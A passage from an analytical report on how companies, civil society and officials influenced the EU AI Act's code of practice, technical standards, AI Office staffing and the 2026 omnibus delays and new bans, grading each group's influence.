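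The other 350 or so organisations attended working group meetings and crowded plenary sessions. They had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During meetings they could not unmute or write comments, only react with emojis. Sources told the Observatory that they never received the minutes of the companies' workshops, despite a commitment to share them.

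Google complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers in the process, which was true by head count. A Commission spokesperson told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels, which is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops.

A better defence of the workshops is that the code would apply only to the developers, and the experts needed to ask them which tests were feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain also pointed out that the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. But neither point explains the missing minutes, or why civil society got a workshop of its own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, said the organisers told participants at that workshop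 that only minor changes were still possible.

Some obstacles were mundane. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. If Klüver is right that coalitions win or lose together, the missing list mattered more than the emojis did.

The Commission also hired consultants to support the AI Office: the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies. The Observatory found that Wavestone was a Microsoft partner, that Accenture, which works with several model developers, had bought Intellera, and that the Centre's paying members included all the largest technology companies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.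 The consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. Their summaries could have tilted the debate, but nobody has shown that they did.

### Discrimination and severe risks in successive drafts

The main dispute over safety and rights was about which risks a developer must always assess. The table shows how the later drafts treated the two kinds of risk.

| Version | Severe safety risks, such as nuclear weapons or loss of human control | Risks to fundamental rights |
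|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Compulsory | Large-scale illegal discrimination compulsory; most others optional |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Compulsory | Discrimination optional too |
| Final code, July 2025 | Compulsory, with four named risks | For the developer to consider when it looks for further systemic risks |

Between the second and third drafts, Google and Microsoft each sent member states a paper to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" be moved to the optional list. Both papers worded the request identically, which shows that the two rivals had coordinated. The third draft made the change. After that, developers had to look for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Van der Geest objected that the developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

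There is a legal argument for the change, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and much weaker models can also discriminate. But the same definition mentions effects on fundamental rights, and it had not changed since the experts put discrimination on the compulsory list. Since then, the companies had made their request and the political mood in Brussels had shifted. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the US vice president attacked European regulation, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the code would create no "extra burden". The companies' role merits a grade of **probable influence**, higher than the evidence supports for most of the changes that industry won in the Act.

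Assessing severe safety risks stayed compulsory throughout the drafting of the code. The final version lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the code, developers of the largest models should also have qualified outside evaluators test those models, with exceptions such as for models comparable to one already shown to be safe. The Future of Life Institute had asked for independent assessment in July 2023, but the Act did not include it, so safety-focused groups gained through the code part of what they had failed to get in the Act.

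It is less clear how much of this the groups caused. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told the Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation and risk reduction, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Safety measures may have survived partly because companies fought harder over copyright. The experts who wrote the code may also have wanted outside testing regardless of what the groups asked for. The grade is **shared cause**.

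Copyright is the clearest example of a gain that was weakened when others wrote the details. Publishers and authors had secured duties in the Act against the wishes of Google, Microsoft and Meta. The third draft of the code replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". It also replaced a ban on uses that infringe copyright with a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

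Companies had more leverage than any civil society group because the code would be worthless if they refused to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist threatened that the company would stay out unless the text changed significantly, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. Campaigners could only threaten to leave. Reporters Without Borders did leave, while others stayed because they feared that the code would get even weaker without them. Meta refused to sign the final version anyway, so the concessions did not win over every company that had asked for them.

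### Who works in the AI Office

The AI Office decides whether a company's own risk assessment is good enough, so whom it hires affects how much the code matters in practice. *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) reported that many officials in the office's safety unit had links to effective altruism, and that a risk agenda focused on catastrophes was gaining influence there. The article contrasted that agenda with a tradition of AI ethics centred on human rights.

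Dür listed the choice of decision-makers among the routes to influence, and appointments of this kind could matter more than meetings. But a link to a movement can mean anything from a past grant to a shared reading list, and it doesn't show that an organisation placed anyone. Low pay may be a simpler explanation. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the office's trouble filling posts to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all member states. An employer that pays badly tends to attract people who care strongly about the subject, including those who fear catastrophe from AI.

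Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told a Polish MEP the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. In July 2026 The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. That is a small team to check the work of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and five MEPs from different political groups had complained to the Commission about the office's resources in May. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people as enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain thinks the EU will need at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

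Rights groups and safety-focused groups are both worse off if nobody at the AI Office has time to read the companies' reports, but they disagree about what its next recruits should know. That question became more pressing in 2026, when the AI omnibus gave the office sole charge of most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If Google sold a hiring tool based on its Gemini model, the AI Office would check it for discrimination, which requires staff who know equality law.

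### Technical standards

Standards have much the same role for high-risk systems as the code has for general-purpose models. The Act requires providers to make high-risk systems accurate and allow human oversight, and standards set out the measurements and procedures for doing so. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. JTC 21, a joint committee of two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for the AI Act.

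In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe a committee drawn largely from industry, where a lack of resources holds civil society back. They warn that this could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Two of the three work for The Future Society, which lobbied on the Act, so they have a stake in the argument, but there is little doubt about the imbalance.

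Corporate Europe Observatory has reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Like the Observatory's counts of meetings, this figure depends on how it classified people, and a consultant may work for both public authorities and software firms. The figure also doesn't measure voting power, because national standards bodies cast the formal votes. But holding most of the seats gives companies more people to draft and comment on the text, which probably matters more than votes in a committee that seeks consensus.

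Experts usually join through their national standards body. Some of these bodies charge fees, which vary, but a small group must find it harder to provide someone who understands both machine learning and the law for several years. Ki and colleagues' interviewees had already said that they could not afford such people. A technology company can send an engineer who would otherwise be working on a product the standards cover.

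It matters who drafts the standards because a standard can settle a question that legislators left open. For example, the Act doesn't specify how many more errors a hiring system may make for women than for men before its training data count as inadequate. Campaigners who got the data requirement into the Act can argue for a figure in JTC 21 only if they have a seat there.

### The campaign for delay

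The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules on the grounds that late standards and the slow creation of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had contributed to the problem by missing its deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Nothing suggests that companies slowed the standards committee down on purpose, although they benefited from the delay.

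In April 2025 the US government's mission to the EU pressed for a pause in implementing the Act, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article by the public policy professor Philip Haynes, adds that large technology companies lobbied for more time and simpler rules, and that the German chancellor Friedrich Merz argued that regulation was impeding industrial AI.

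The companies had asked the Commission to postpone both the duties for general-purpose models and the high-risk rules. The duties took effect in August 2025, three weeks after the code was ready, but the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, for which no standards were ready. Lobbying alone can't explain why the Commission proposed only one of the delays. The missing standards gave it a reason it could defend in public, and the lobbying probably made it more willing to use that reason. The grade is **shared cause**.

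The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 would have started the high-risk rules only once standards and guidance were available, but no later than December 2027 for the listed areas and August 2028 for products. Digital Watch's *Civil society urges stronger EU AI Act protections* reports that ARTICLE 19 and more than 40 other organisations opposed the changes. They argued that people would lack adequate protection from high-risk systems in areas such as education and biometric identification, and called on legislators to restore transparency requirements and oversight powers.

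The Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but a dispute over products covered by EU safety law delayed it, according to Mondaq. Digital Policy Alert dates the agreement to 7 May, the Parliament's final vote to 16 June and the Council's to 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

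This calendar reversed the time pressure of December 2023, which had weighed mostly on the Parliament. If the omnibus talks had failed, the full high-risk rules would have applied on 2 August without standards in place, an outcome companies and most governments wanted to avoid. This strengthened the position of members of the Parliament who wanted something in return for the delay.

### What the omnibus did to each gain

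| Provision | Act of 2024 | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for the listed areas | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028; separate rules for machinery |
| Registration of systems exempted by their provider | Required | Required, with a shorter form |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Required | Required, but deployers can reuse their data protection assessment |
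| Staff knowledge of AI | Ensure a sufficient level | Take measures to support it |
| Bans | Eight | The same eight, plus AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material |

Whether the registration duty counts as a lasting gain depends on the baseline. The Commission had proposed dropping the duty to register exempted systems, which would have left no public record of which products had avoided the high-risk class. The European Parliament and the Council kept the duty and called it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in a recital. But they cut the form's short summary of the provider's reasons and its list of countries where the system is on sale. A campaigner can still find out that a provider has exempted its CV-reading program and which of the four conditions it relies on, but only an authority can ask for the reasoning.

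This is a gain for the groups compared with the November proposal, but a modest loss compared with the 2024 Act. ARTICLE 19's coalition had asked for transparency requirements to be restored, and something close to that happened. However, the EU's data protection authorities had also delivered an opinion on the proposal in January 2026, and both legislators had written registration into the Act only two years earlier. Without testimony from a negotiator, the grade is **shared cause**.

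The 2026 changes only slightly weakened the impact assessment, which the Council presidency had called "light" in its 2024 version. Deployers may now copy or refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment that the GDPR already requires, and the AI Office's questionnaire may come with an automated tool. If deployers can complete most of the form this way, it will not make them think hard about benefit claimants.

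The delay did more damage than the edits. It covers the whole section of the Act on the duties of providers and deployers, including the impact assessment and the accessibility duty that the European Disability Forum won in 2023. Some products may never have to comply, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. The omnibus clarifies that a provider that has sold a single unit by then can keep selling the same model.

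If a firm launches a program in November 2027 to rank job applicants, it can sell that version to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to launch before August 2026 to get this exemption. The postponement therefore adds 16 months of new products to those that may never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

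Some smaller changes also went against the groups. The 2024 Act let equality bodies and other rights authorities directly request documentation created under the Act. They must now request it through the market surveillance authority, though they keep any powers they have under other laws. The Commission also lost its power to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU, so the code for general-purpose models will stay voluntary unless legislators change the law again. Outside the omnibus, the Commission abandoned its proposed directive on liability for AI, which would have helped people claim compensation for harm.

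Machine makers benefited from the omnibus, which takes machinery out of the Act's ordinary high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the separate law on machines by August 2028. It may also relax individual requirements for other products if their own safety laws protect people equally well.

### Who won the ban on intimate images

The omnibus, which was supposed to simplify the Act, added a ban. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell an AI system in the EU that is designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers general image generators if users can reliably produce such material with them and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Using a system to make such material is banned too.

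ALFIE credits Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's rapporteurs, with championing the ban as part of a wider concern for civil liberties. The other lead negotiator, Arba Kokalari, mainly promoted the omnibus as a way to cut bureaucracy. The Parliament's good bargaining position would have helped McNamara.

The spread of "nudification" apps also helped him. Legislators said they acted because these apps had become widespread since they adopted the Act, so a product had again changed the debate, as ChatGPT did in 2022. The ban also had few natural opponents, since no government or large company would want to defend such apps, and the condition about reasonable precautions protects companies that make ordinary image generators. Campaigners against sexual violence may have contributed, but on the available evidence the grade is **shared cause**, with McNamara and the spread of the apps as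 the main causes.

The omnibus also gives rights groups a precedent, since it shows that legislators will reopen the list of bans when a harm is visible and its victims are sympathetic. In November 2021 these groups had asked for a way to add bans without passing a new law, but they did not get one. The omnibus did nothing for migrants, whose advocates had won the least in 2023.

### The skipped consultation

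ARTICLE 19's coalition also complained that the Commission had prepared the omnibus without an impact assessment or public consultation, contrary to its standard procedure. An official finding seems to support this complaint, but it concerns other laws.

In its *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three sets of urgent proposals. The proposals concerned companies' sustainability duties (Omnibus I; Kergueno and colleagues traced the lobbying on it), migrant smuggling and farm policy. The inquiry did not cover the AI omnibus or the data omnibus, so it is wrong to cite the decision as a ruling on the AI omnibus.

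The Ombudsman's reasoning also bears on the AI omnibus. The Commission's rules allow it to skip steps in urgent cases but don't define urgency, and the Ombudsman objected that the Commission's leaders could treat any situation as urgent. For Omnibus I, the Commission's departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. On 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, the Ombudsman recommended that the rules define urgency.

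The Commission agreed to reflect on clearer criteria and published a list in April 2026. One criterion, a "political context creating a need for urgent action", would cover almost anything. The Commission also promised targeted consultations, but the civil society organisations that had complained pointed out that one suggested format, the "reality check", usually includes only companies. The Ombudsman closed the cases on 23 June 2026 without being fully satisfied. Such a complaint cannot undo a law, and this one did not delay the next proposals, but it gives groups a published standard to quote when the Commission skips a consultation again.

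### The case for simplification

The Commission's argument for the omnibus is stronger than the procedure it followed. If a requirement takes effect before anyone has defined it, companies will either spend money on the wrong measures or wait. Overlapping laws can force a manufacturer to document the same risk twice. The omnibus also extends some of the relief for small firms to slightly larger ones, so that a growing company doesn't face the full rules all at once. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission expects the wider package to save €5 billion by 2029. That figure includes changes to privacy, cookie and data-sharing rules, so it doesn't measure what the AI Act costs. Without a full impact assessment, the public also has less evidence to check it against.

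In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real", since Brussels has only bought time. This is useful evidence that the groups' gains lasted, because a legal scholar who wanted the substance cut back found most of it still there.

Companies complained as well. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about all of the EU's simplification laws. Many found the effort too slow, costly and complicated, and a BusinessEurope official said it was drowning in inertia. Lobbyists have reason to sound disappointed while more proposals are on the way. Still, the complaints fit the history of the AI omnibus, in which companies won more time and some relief from paperwork but few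 changes to what the Act will eventually require.

### The data omnibus

The other half of the package, which would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies, is still under negotiation. It matters for the AI Act because data protection law covers some things the Act does not, such as private companies' use of live facial recognition.

The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that the GDPR would not cover some pseudonymised data, from which a company has removed names and other direct identifiers. This would have made it easier to train AI on people's data without asking them. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that trade unions, consumer organisations and many civil society groups attacked the package as the largest step backwards for digital rights, while business welcomed it.

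The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification. The position keeps the current definition of personal data, as the critics wanted, but adds new rules on pseudonymisation to make AI training easier. It would also let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", subject to a right to object. Companies had defended the same legal ground during the original GDPR negotiations. Helen McEntee, the Irish foreign affairs and trade minister, said the agreement would maintain "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

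The governments also rejected the one idea civil society had welcomed, a single setting (in the browser, for example) that websites would have to respect instead of showing cookie banners. Germany and France had opposed it as bad for European business. Germany still voted against the final position, as did Austria and Estonia.

Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores the amendments by their effect on privacy, gives the Greens +17 and the Social Democrats and the Left +12 each. Activists who sorted the GDPR amendments more than ten years ago found that the same three groups supported stronger protection. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the trilogue will follow.
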